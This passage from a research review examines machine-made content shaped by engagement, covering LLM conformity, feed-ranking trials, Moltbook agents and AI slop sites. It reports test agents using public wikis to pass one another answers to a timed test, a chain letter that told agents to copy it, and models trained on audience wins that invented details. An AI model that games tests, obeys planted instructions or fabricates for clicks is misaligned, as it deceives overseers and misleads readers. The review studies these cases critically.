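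Part of the gap may come from the design. Music Lab's visitors heard the songs, which probably gave them firmer opinions than the models formed from reading lyrics. The agents also saw the counts again, beside the lyrics, when they decided what to recommend. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, the crowd strayed less, though the main patterns held. The researchers treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and say a matched experiment with people is still needed. They also tested each model only among copies of itself, whereas pipelines on the web run on several different models.

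More capable models herded less. With the ordered list, the rank correlation between the 13 models' scores on a general index of ability and their divergence was −0.85. The leading models of late 2026 are stronger than any of those tested, so they may well herd even less. But less herding did not guarantee self-correction, and an operator who earns half a cent per view has a strong incentive to use the cheapest adequate model, which is more likely to be a small one.

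Other researchers have borrowed a method from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s had actors give a wrong answer aloud before the real subject answered. Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, linked models' conformity to group size and task difficulty, according to the summary by Hashemi and colleagues. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that group size mattered less, and that five other participants often swayed a model at least as much as ten did. All the frontier models in that test conformed, but mainly towards answers close to those they would have given anyway. The researchers suggest that several small, plausible steps would move a model further than one large one. A trend signal that drifts a little each day could supply such steps, though nobody has tested this.

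Models can conform to a group even when they aren't told to fit in. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents with a private objection joined a group conversation. When the prompt said that the others seemed supportive and gave the agents the goal of fitting in, 64% of GPT-4o-mini agents and 82% of Qwen3 235B agents conformed. When the prompt included neither, 53% and 69% still did. Afterwards, the agents estimated how many of the others objected. The true figure was 80%, and their estimates were 14 to 38 percentage points too low, depending on the model. A pipeline that counted supportive comments in such a conversation would overestimate how many participants agreed in private.

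### What engagement ranking promotes

On a social platform, popularity has most of its effect through the order of the feed, and the most direct way to test that effect is to give some users a different order. Twitter staff and outside academics did this by randomly assigning about two million users to a chronological feed. According to a summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), the ranked feed amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. The researchers found no evidence that it favoured extreme groups.

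For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the ranked and chronological Twitter feeds of the same users and asked them about the tweets. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said the hostile ones made them feel worse about that side. The researchers then estimated that ranking tweets by what users said they wanted would make angry, partisan and hostile tweets less common, but might also show users more tweets that agreed with their existing views.

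In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a time-ordered feed for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change detectably.

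Two trials on X did find effects. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned American users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from time order to ranking used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several current issues, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. People who switched the other way did not move back, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party.

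Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, did change feelings towards the other party. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Feelings shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. This trial may have found an effect where the others did not because it changed only one kind of content. Switching off a whole ranking system changes many things at once, and some of those changes may cancel out.

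All of these trials changed the feeds of only a small share of users, which gives writers little reason to write differently. Changing everybody's feed would give them a reason. In the clickbait model of Immorlica and colleagues, the harm from engagement ranking comes largely from writers adapting to it. A small effect on attitudes in such a trial therefore doesn't show that engagement ranking has little effect on what gets made, which is the part of the loop most relevant to content pipelines.

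### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a setup closer to a working pipeline. They had a model write texts, let an audience choose between them, and trained the model on the winners. They did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, for sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about news articles.

For each training article, the model wrote two posts. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different invented biographies, each commented on the posts and chose one. In the first training method, the model learned from the post that most readers chose. In the second, it also learned to predict the readers' comments. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful.

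After training with the second method, Qwen's posts beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. A separate checking model, GPT-4o, detected disinformation in 4.8% of Qwen's posts on 1,024 new articles, up from 1.7% before training. El and Zou report this as an increase of 188.6%, which is a rise from about 17 posts to about 49. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post gave 80.

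With the same method, Llama's disinformation rate fell instead, from 7.8% to 5.5%, though it was still higher than Qwen's. Its win rate improved by 2.4 points. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with readers described only by facts such as age, education and income. The rate of disinformation in social media posts changed as follows:

| Model and training method | Readers with biographies | Readers with demographic profiles |
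|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning posts only | +139% | −12% |
| Qwen, winning posts and comments | +189% | +77% |
| Llama, winning posts only | −15% | −25% |
| Llama, winning posts and comments | −29% | −3% |

Five of the eight figures are negative, so this experiment does not show that training for engagement generally makes a model's posts less truthful. Results on the other tasks were more consistent. Populist rhetoric in election statements and misrepresentation in sales pitches rose with both models, both methods and both kinds of reader, though some of the increases in misrepresentation were small compared with the variation between repeated checks.

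Qwen's result is easy to explain because the readers judged the posts without the articles. An invented detail could therefore make a post more striking without any penalty. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish a fabrication. People checked GPT-4o's labels on only 20 examples for each kind of bad behaviour, and for social media disinformation they agreed with 18 of the 20 labels. When the disinformation rate is around 2%, a few false alarms per hundred posts could account for much of it.

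El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's commercial service. OpenAI's safeguards blocked the election material, but the researchers met no comparable barrier to training for sales or social media engagement.

Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, replaced the readers with arithmetic. Each user in their simulated network has an opinion x between 0 and 1, and software gives each post a leaning s on the same scale, based on its sentiment. A user who sees the post engages with it if

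|s − x| ≤ 0.2

and thereby passes it on to followers. A user at 0.3 would engage with a post at 0.15 but not with one at 0.6. The model, Gemma-2B, posts from one position in the network and receives a reward of √(f × A), where A is the number of users who engaged and f is a readability score that discourages gibberish. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward posts more likely.

Before training, Gemma wrote cheerful completions of the sentence "Cats are the most...". In networks where most users disliked the topic, it learned to write negative ones without being told which side to take, and it reached more users than Llama 3.1 70B or ChatGPT-4o, which are far larger but had no such training. An operator who trained a model only on engagement could unintentionally give it a political slant in the same way.

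The researchers also used a network of 7,589 Twitter users who had discussed Brexit. Their engagement rule predicted that a generated post in favour of leaving the European Union would engage 2,799 of them, against 2,700 for a real tweet. For Remain, it predicted 2,422 for a generated post and 3,739 for a real one. Coppolillo and colleagues call the levels highly comparable, which is reasonable for the Leave posts but overstates the similarity of the Remain posts. The rule takes no account of truth, or of much else besides sentiment, so the generated Remain post's predicted engagement was not reduced by its calling Brexit "the most gravity issue facing the UK".

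### Whether models prefer machine-written text

Machine-made content could gain an advantage without any human clicks if ranking software favors its writing style. In *Neural Retrievers Are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite human passages while keeping the meaning. They then tested neural retrievers, search programs that match queries to documents by meaning, not only by shared words. The retrievers tended to rank the rewritten versions above the originals.

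In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models acting as judges. They asked models to choose between pairs of items, such as products or academic papers, with one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models chose the machine-described item more often than human judges did. The human comparison matters because the machine's description may be clearer, and preferring clearer writing is not a bias.

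Later work suggests that the preference depends on the type of search software. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang and colleagues (2025) concluded that older programs that match words favour documents whose words are distributed like those of the query, with no built-in preference for human or AI authors. If this holds more widely, the advantage would come from features of the text, such as smooth and predictable wording, and could change whenever writing models or search software changed. None of these three studies measured traffic to real websites.

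*The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) examines how well recommenders work when they learn from machine-written text. A language model produced synthetic versions of TripAdvisor hotel reviews, matched to each user's ratings. A recommender trained on the human reviews made better predictions than one trained on the synthetic reviews, even when both were tested on synthetic text. Synthetic reviews were still better than none. A platform whose reviews gradually became machine-written could therefore lose accuracy without any obvious failure, because its recommender would still outperform one that used no text.

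### Simulated readers and real ones

Several of these results depend on simulated audiences, and the evidence that these audiences resemble real ones is mixed. In one direct check, El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the trained version, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), and the simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time.

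That is a close match, but it covers one model and one task, and the participants stated a preference without spending any money. El and Zou did not run the same test on the social media posts, where false claims had risen most. For those posts, the choice between biographies and demographic profiles determined whether Qwen showed an increase or a decrease under the first training method, so an operator's real readers could push a model either way. El and Zou also note that simulated readers may favour posts written in a style like their own, and all of theirs ran on the same model.

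The Music Lab repetition suggests that errors could grow when simulated readers also see one another's choices. Most of the models tested followed the counts more closely than people did and corrected themselves less, so a simulation might correctly predict which of two posts people prefer but exaggerate the winner's lead. A forecast of next week's trending topics based on such simulated readers would probably predict too much concentration.

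The mismatch shrinks when the real audience also consists of models. El and Zou give the example of shoppers who let an AI assistant buy for them. The simulated customers used to train a seller's model would then resemble the real buyers, and learning what people like would improve the model little.

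## What AI agents did on a social network of their own

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what the models could see. On Moltbook, a website that opened in late January 2026, AI agents post, comment and vote on their own schedules. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act without a person approving each step. Machines supply most of the content and engagement on Moltbook, so it is a good place to look for machine-made content that follows machine engagement. But it is only a partial example of the loop, because popular posts earn votes rather than advertising income, and agents don't have to pick popular topics.

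### The site and its history

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents publish posts in communities called submolts, vote on one another's posts, and accumulate a score called karma. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for operating agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which an agent wakes every four hours or more, reads some of the site, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again. The agent's owner sets its personality in one file. Moltbook supplies a second file with instructions for using the site and suggested subjects, such as something the agent helped its human with that day.

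More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and Moltbook soon claimed 1.5 million. Then researchers at the security company Wiz found its database open to anyone. The records showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled all the agents, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post in any agent's name. Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's login before reopening on 3 February. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought the site on 10 March. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a public record of the site's activity, shows no visible break in posting or commenting around the date of the sale.

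Activity on Moltbook peaked in early February. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) counted 4.4 million comments on 5 February and 371,221 posts on 9 February, the busiest days for each. By 6 October, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) had collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 agents for *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. Moltbook had reported 2.36 million posts by the end of March, so agents published roughly 10,000 a day between then and October. The number of active agents hardly grew, as Ayan had already counted 175,036 in the first two months.

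### How far people steered the agents

Owners can tell an agent to post at any moment. Ning Li tried to estimate how often they did so from the timing of posts, reasoning that an agent following its schedule posts at fairly even intervals and that a person's prompts make the intervals uneven. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Li classified agents with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

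These percentages are less reliable than they look. An OpenClaw agent decides each time it wakes whether to post. If it posts with probability p each time, the expected ratio is √(1 − p), so an agent running without human intervention counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. The shutdown can also distort the ratio. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour gap and ten times after it, would score about 1.5 and count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the gap.

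Li tested the method mainly against Moltbook's reopening after the shutdown. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents posting had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which Li takes as a sign that people were reconnecting their agents by hand. But Li also reports an unusually high share of regular agents, 47.9%, in the first few days after the reopening, and explains this by saying that they needed no reconnection, although Moltbook had reset every login. The start and end times Li gives for the shutdown are also almost 68 hours apart, not 44.

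Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a religion called Crustafarianism. None began with an agent that clearly posted on a regular schedule, and five became less than half as common after the reopening, though they may have been fads that were already fading. Still, because owners are so closely involved, a topic that spreads on Moltbook may be spreading among the people who run the agents.

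### The token-minting flood

Most posts on Moltbook are short lines of code that agents publish to claim, or mint, digital tokens. They use MBC-20, a system created by outside developers, in which a separate website reads the posts and credits the tokens. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that minting accounted for 57.2% of about 1.04 million posts in the site's first month, and for 96% of posts on 9 February. Ayan, who also counted related posts such as token launches, put the share at 62.8% over 61 days. Only 8.2% of posts in this broader group received a comment, compared with 61.3% of posts in ordinary language.

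The flood is the clearest case on Moltbook of a format spreading because it was rewarded, though the reward was tokens rather than votes. Ayan attributes the spread to owners who configured their agents to take part, so it is better evidence about owners than about what agents choose on their own.

Feng and colleagues also found 886 ordinary-language posts about the flood, a third of them complaints, in 90 communities devoted to other subjects. Sixty of those communities had received no minting posts, so the agents writing there, or their owners, must have learned of it elsewhere. This is some evidence that the topic spread between communities, but 886 posts is a small number on a site with a million.

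### What gets votes and comments

A small share of posts gets most of the votes. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. An early crawl of nearly 100,000 posts, cited by Ning Li, gave a Gini coefficient of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. The highest score in the Observatory Archive is 8,014, and only 1,174 posts scored above 100.

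Some of this inequality probably reflects manipulation. Early on, Moltbook had no limit on how fast an account could act. One agent in Feng and colleagues' data had about 14.6 million karma, more than the 13.5 million votes De Marzo and colleagues counted on all posts over eight months, after removing threads flooded by spam. Ordinary votes on posts can hardly explain that score.

The most-upvoted posts in the Archive discuss agent security, tool use and memory management. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) similarly found that posts about agents' own memory and design drew more comments than posts about human culture. In Ning Li's data, posts on the subjects suggested in Moltbook's instructions averaged 38 upvotes, against 8 for the rest. This difference may not reflect a preference for those subjects, because only 17% of the posts on them contained promotional material,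 compared with 53% of the others.

*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found that agents with more karma also tend to have more followers, but that follower counts correlate only weakly with the number of posts (0.25). It concludes that agents have learned to filter out noise. Minting could produce the same pattern, since an account can publish thousands of lines of code without giving anyone a reason to follow it.

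Comments are an even less reliable engagement metric than votes. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Ning Li's early data, nearly all of them on 5 February. Over eight months, De Marzo and colleagues found that spam had flooded 0.8% of posts, but those posts held about half of the comments the researchers had stored.

Even without the spam, comments and votes have an unusual relationship on Moltbook. De Marzo and colleagues found that, on average,

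upvotes ∝ commentsᵝ

with β of about 0.79, whereas on Reddit it is about 1. A thread with ten times as many comments therefore has about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, and ten times as many on Reddit. The researchers tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes or arguments in the comments could account for the gap, and none did. Whatever the cause, a trend signal built on comments would exaggerate how well liked the busiest threads are.

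It is also unclear how closely agents read the posts they comment on. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that comments share only 3.2% of their vocabulary with the post, and interprets this as a sign that they are generic. But this measure divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two texts combined, so a comment of 40 different words, all taken from a post with 400, would score only 10%. Ayan's test is better because it has a baseline. Comments were closer in meaning to the posts they answered (0.182) than to randomly chosen posts (0.117), so agents do respond to the subject, but loosely.

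### Whether agents follow their own successes

If an agent used votes the way a pipeline uses clicks, it would write more posts like its most popular ones. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for this in 290,251 posts published up to 8 February. They calculate their measure, net progress, as follows.

1. Put an agent's posts in order of time and divide them into windows of, for example, ten.
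2. Convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. In one window, take the three posts with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and average the lists in each group.
4. Average all ten posts in that window, and all ten in the next.
5. Measure how far each window's average is from the high-scoring group and from the low-scoring group. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for lists that point in the same direction.
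6. Subtract one change in distance from the other:

NP = Δlow − Δhigh

Each Δ is the next window's distance from that group minus the current window's distance. If the distance from the high-scoring posts rises from 0.20 to 0.24 and the distance from the low-scoring posts rises from 0.20 to 0.30, net progress is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The positive result means the agent has moved towards its successes. Both distances tend to rise because the current window contains the high-scoring and low-scoring posts and the next one does not, and the subtraction removes this shared rise.

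Li and colleagues then shuffled the scores within each window and repeated the calculation to see what net progress would look like if votes were unrelated to content. The real and shuffled results overlapped almost completely, and both centred on zero. The same was true when they compared short sequences of words instead of meaning.

Individual posts also remained very different from one another, although the average content of a day's posts barely changed after the first few days. Each post's ten nearest neighbours grew more similar only during the first three days. However, Li and colleagues had removed posts that agents repeated word for word more than 1,000 times, so these results apply only to the remaining posts. In another early sample, described in *Let There Be Claws* (2026), boilerplate such as minting commands made up nearly a third of the posts in the ten largest topics.

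The test could also miss some kinds of adaptation. With windows of ten posts, it covers only agents that posted at least 20 times, and the median agent in Ayan's data posted three times. Votes are also a weak signal. In De Marzo and colleagues' data, the median was about four upvotes even among posts with at least one comment and one upvote, so an agent's "best" and "worst" posts may differ by only a vote or two. A response to rare, very large successes would also be hard to detect with this test.

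Feng and colleagues studied a month of activity by 148,335 agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that votes encourage agents, especially popular ones, to post more. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share averaged about 60% among agents with the highest karma and about 35% among those with karma near 5.

They treat any share above 50% as an increase, but the share expected by chance is lower. If the top post falls at random among n posts, the expected share after it is (n − 1)/2n, which is 33% for an agent with three posts and 47.5% for one with twenty. The 35% is therefore about what chance would produce if low-karma agents posted little. Timing may explain the 60%. In Ayan's data, half of all comments had appeared by the ninth day, but half of all posts only by the sixteenth, so early posts received more attention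 each. An agent that posted steadily would therefore tend to make its top post early, before most of its other posts.

Feng and colleagues also measured how closely agents' posts matched their written personas, using 9,214 agents that had a persona and at least three posts. Mean similarity fell from 0.345 before an agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents drifted away from their personas. The researchers attribute the drift to the reward of upvotes. But they did not repeat the calculation around a randomly chosen post, or compare agents with others over the same days, so something else that changed over time could be responsible.

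Feng and colleagues found that agents' posts and comments became less similar to their personas over time, whatever votes the agents had received. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average of similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. New agents often start by introducing themselves, and an introduction tends to resemble a persona. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) found that the community for introductions was the second largest in the site's first 12 days.

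Simply subtracting this background decline from the later drop would be wrong, because the two sets of figures do not seem comparable. When Feng and colleagues paired personas with text from random agents, the median similarity was 0.49, higher than both 0.345 and 0.256.

The minting flood could account for some of the drift. Suppose an ordinary post's similarity to the persona is 0.345 and that of a line of minting code is 0.05, a figure invented for illustration. If 30% of an agent's later posts were minting code, its average would fall to 0.256, which would account for the entire reported drop. Feng and colleagues don't mention removing minting posts from this test. Li and colleagues' data are less exposed to the problem because they end the day before the flood peaked and exclude the most repeated posts.

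But Ayan's figures suggest the flood was not the main cause of the drift. Only 6,362 agents, or 3.7%, both minted and wrote ordinary posts. They could still make up much of a sample of 9,214, but most moved in the wrong direction to explain the drift. Of those active for at least a week, 59% shifted towards ordinary posts and 19% towards minting.

The two studies also measure different things. An agent can drift from its persona without its posts becoming more like its most popular ones, so both sets of numbers may be correct. The comparison with shuffled scores is much stronger evidence on whether votes cause the change, and it suggests that most active agents were not adjusting to their votes in those first weeks.

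### Whether agents copy one another

A pipeline that uses a trend signal draws on other people's successes as well as its own. Neither study tests whether agents copy the topics of other agents' popular posts, though Li and colleagues come close. They compared the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on a post with the 20 it made afterward. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones were, and the results were similar for random posts from the same day. But the test does not single out popular posts, and the influence of any one post is unlikely to be visible when an agent comments on hundreds.

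Agents may also be poor at identifying what is popular. Li and colleagues published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one of those had comments that pointed to real accounts or posts.

In Ning Li's data, when one agent commented on another's post for the first time, the post had fewer than 10 upvotes in 85.9% of cases and between 100 and 999 in 0.5%. Agents may still have favored popular posts, because posts with that many upvotes are rare. If the Observatory Archive held the 2.73 million posts that Brach and colleagues report, about 0.04% of them scored above 100.

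*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a chain letter with explicit instructions for Moltbook agents to copy it. Agents were to post in a particular community, save the instruction in memory and add the letter's full text to all their future posts. Some agents obeyed, but seven bots posting at equal rates wrote most of the community's posts, and activity soon died down when they stopped. The letter spread at most one step from its source.

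Copying was much stronger on some small German wikis, which had no votes. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit these wikis and used them to pass one another answers to a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed the complete record of edits. Agents arriving at a wiki could see a list of the latest changes. A page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 entries in the list attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing among the listed pages.

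Visibility affected which pages agents chose far more than past popularity did. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier contributors, a page with ten recent entries was about eight times as likely to be chosen next as a page with one. Among pages with similar numbers of recent entries, a page with 50 earlier contributors was no more likely to be chosen than a page with a few. In a simulation, agents started a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a random entry from the last 100. This nearly reproduced the observed concentration, with 2.8% of simulated pages attracting at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% of real pages.

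In the earlier share equation, this is close to proportional copying (g = 1), which does not by itself enlarge a lead. Some pages still grew large because each edit moved the page back to the top of the list. A trend signal that ranks recent activity could concentrate topics in the same way, even if the pipelines using it did not favor the leading topic.

The page result could also have arisen without any copying, because many agents had the same task at the same time and needed the same page. If a fifth of the active agents were working on one task, its page would get about a fifth of the recent edits and about a fifth of the next ones.

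The usernames are harder to explain that way, because the test didn't specify what the agents should call themselves. When two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten new names did too. Agents also copied formats, such as whether to write "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round. When the more common form on the page they were editing differed from the one in the wiki's recent edits, they used the page's form 72% of the time.

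The wiki agents lasted about an hour and had no memory of earlier runs, whereas a Moltbook agent has a lasting persona and often an owner with plans for it. This may explain why the wiki agents copied so much and the Moltbook agents so little. A pipeline instructed to write about whatever is trending is probably more like the wiki agents.

### Moltbook posts as training text

Moltbook's posts are public, so developers may collect them to train later models. To test the possible effect, Brach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on about 232,000 posts from the site's first 12 days, then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The model's score on the version with one correct answer per question fell from 36.6% to 23.1% after the lightest training and to 18.7% after the heaviest.

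Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered the score to about 21% at every strength. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from training this model on forum posts of any kind, with Moltbook adding at most a little at the heaviest setting.

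## Investigations of the people and platforms running such pipelines

The owner of a website full of advertisements can make a living by following clicks, a stronger incentive than an agent on Moltbook has to follow votes. Journalists and fraud researchers have exposed many businesses that follow clicks with machine-made content. Some operators left their prompts or audience figures publicly accessible, which is good evidence of how they work. Investigators have had to rely more on operators' own accounts of how they choose topics, and those who sell growth services have reason to exaggerate.

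### Ready-made sites and paid likes

By 2024 the tools were cheap and easy to find. For *I Paid $365.63 to Replace 404 Media With AI*, a reporter at 404 Media hired a freelancer in Turkey to build an automated technology news site. The freelancer charged $250, and the rest went on a domain name and a year's hosting ($59.88), a WordPress plugin ($42), and taxes and fees. The software collected articles from five publications, including 404 Media itself, and had ChatGPT rewrite them. On one Monday in June it published 53 articles. The reporter found no factual errors, though some articles mentioned an unnamed "author", meaning the journalist whose work the software had copied.

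This site didn't use engagement to choose its topics. It rewrote what its five sources published, and almost nobody visited. The plugin had been on sale since 2011, when its users paired it with "spinners", programs that replace words with synonyms, so the language model was doing a job that spinners had done before. But the freelancer told 404 Media that such sites had become a tool for finding trending topics, which an editor could then write about with the help of the generated text.

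On Facebook, people were already copying popular AI-generated images. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes a Hindi-language YouTube lesson in which the influencer Gyan Abhishek scrolls through a page of these images, points out which ones have the most likes, and tells viewers to make more of the same. One image, of a man being eaten by bugs, had 700 likes in a few hours. Abhishek says that Facebook pays $100 for 1,000 likes and that this image must have earned $100, though at that rate it would have earned $70.

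Koebler reports that Facebook was paying people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for such images, but the pay rate is the influencer's claim. The lesson teaches people to do most of the loop by hand, by finding machine-made content that gets reactions, generating something similar and collecting the bonus.

### The spark

Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist who writes for the news site Next, has tracked machine-made news sites since early 2024. Many of them aim at Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles on Android phones and in Google's apps. Manach described the usual method to Waugh (2025), in *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings*:

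1. Buy an expired domain name that Google News or Discover used to index.
2. Install a light WordPress theme that loads quickly on phones.
3. Look at what is trending on social networks.
4. Generate several articles about those trends, with clickbait titles and large pictures.
5. Post the links in Facebook groups, or buy clicks from a click farm.
6. Hope that one or more of the articles will "pop" on Discover.

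Operators call the fifth step the spark (*étincelle* in French). A burst of early clicks may cause a recommender to treat a new article as increasingly popular. The clicks can come from members of a Facebook group, who are real people and might read the article, or from a click farm, whose paid clicks aren't evidence that anyone is interested in it.

Operators use the spark to try to boost a single article, much as a burst of fake clicks boosted a topic in the share equation. Manach's account is good evidence that operators try this, but it doesn't compare articles that got a spark with articles that didn't. The experiment with artificial up-votes on comments suggests that the boost is useful but limited.

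The method also relies on repeated attempts. In *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026), Manach says he had seen one journalist publish 500 articles a day, including several versions of the same story, to improve the odds of a recommendation. Some operators invent the news. In November 2025, one of the top stories on Discover in Britain, from a site called "mountainbrooksolarproject", promised free television licences to people over 60. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, rated it fully AI-generated.

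That month Waugh also searched for a supposed change to British bus passes and found dozens of sites carrying the same false story. Because the rule was invented, the sites almost certainly shared a source, so either one operator ran them all or they were copying one another. Manach says that journalists elsewhere have also picked up a false story from such sites, about annual inspections for cars more than ten years old. In *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025), he adds that more and more machine-made articles are generated from other machine-made articles, but he gives no figure.

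The method spread through video tutorials, which early users began selling in 2023 and 2024. Some French operators have since told Manach that their home market is overcrowded and that they are looking abroad. Raghavan's theory predicts that producers will spread out as crowding cuts their returns. These operators seem to have done so, but by changing country and language, so they could keep the same method and kinds of story.

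Manach told Jordaan that two operators had earned more than $2 million in three months from one English-language site on Discover. He attributed the income to readers spending a long time on a deceptive article because they were scrutinising it and writing complaints to the editors, which Google's system counted as interest. Jordaan doesn't say how Manach learned the sum or the cause, and only Google could confirm the cause.

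If he is right, removing machine engagement would not have solved the problem, because the readers were real but their attention didn't mean approval. Any pipeline that then imitated the article because of its engagement would have been responding partly to complaints.

### Sites with a past

The first step in Manach's list, buying an expired domain, appears in other investigations. Kate Knibbs of *WIRED* found machine-made articles on the site of The Hairpin, a well-liked blog that had closed. According to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*, she traced more than 2,000 sites to one entrepreneur in Serbia, including the site of the Hong Kong newspaper *Apple Daily*. An old domain can help bring in the first traffic, since search engines already index the site and some former readers still visit.

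Brown Brothers Media, a company run by three brothers, buys established publications instead of waiting for their domains to lapse. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company bought publications on subjects such as space travel, parenting and business, then filled them with machine-made text to attract readers through Google and other platforms. The reporters counted many thousands of such articles published each month. Former insiders told them the company had dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024.

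The company said in 2025 that its sites drew more than 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders cannot easily check. When the reporters began asking questions, the company started deleting large amounts of content. The case shows how an operator can use a publication's reputation to draw traffic to generated articles. The company's volume of output alone does not show that it chose topics based on engagement.

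### Prompts left in public

The best view inside a production system comes from *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026), which describes a network of more than 200 sites whose operators accidentally left their prompts in the code of the web pages. Nagornov, Geles and Bader, who named the network AutoBait, work for DoubleVerify, a company that helps advertisers avoid fraud. DoubleVerify sells a tool for blocking such sites, so it has an interest in making them look threatening, but it also published the prompts, so readers can judge them for themselves.

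The operators used a template with blanks for a title, the summary length and the number of slides. They told the model to write a slideshow that fit the title and put the 5 to 10 most shocking slides first. Each slide was to have a literal headline, such as "A mole with a funny shape", and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words that made the reader feel fear, anger, shock or relief. The model also had to describe a picture for each slide, and an image generator then produced the picture in the style of a casual phone photograph. One prompt included an instruction that the image must not look AI-generated.

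Nobody seems to have checked the prompts very carefully. The trivia quiz prompt required 100 questions, each with its correct answer marked, but also required exactly three marked answers in total. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports that the finished articles often made no sense, and that one of the sites had belonged to a financial blogger who died.

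The published code starts from a finished title, so it does not show how the operators chose topics. They could have written the titles themselves, taken them from a trend signal or repeated those that had earned the most. The prompts also do not change in response to results. Their instructions about fear and shock are the operators' fixed ideas of what keeps people clicking. AutoBait is therefore strong evidence of writing designed for engagement, but it provides little evidence about whether such pipelines learn from engagement.

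DoubleVerify found that the operators of another group of sites made faster adjustments, in this case to the advertisements that bring in visitors. According to Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* (MFA stands for "made for advertising"), the company's tools had flagged websites that normally received only bot traffic but were suddenly attracting people too. The operators could replace the advertisements with very different-looking ones within hours, so that someone who had already fallen for one might click again.

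### Channels that follow their audience

In January 2026 President Trump posted two clips that falsely claimed Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. They came from a YouTube channel that consisted mostly of machine-generated videos about struggling companies, shoppers and teachers in the state. Semafor's *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia* found several more channels that invented stories of decline in states run by Democrats. One, New York Reports, combined a local story about a bank branch closing in Iowa with an article about the same bank opening a large office in Florida. The resulting video, which had nearly 300,000 views, claimed that the bank was leaving California with $16 billion.

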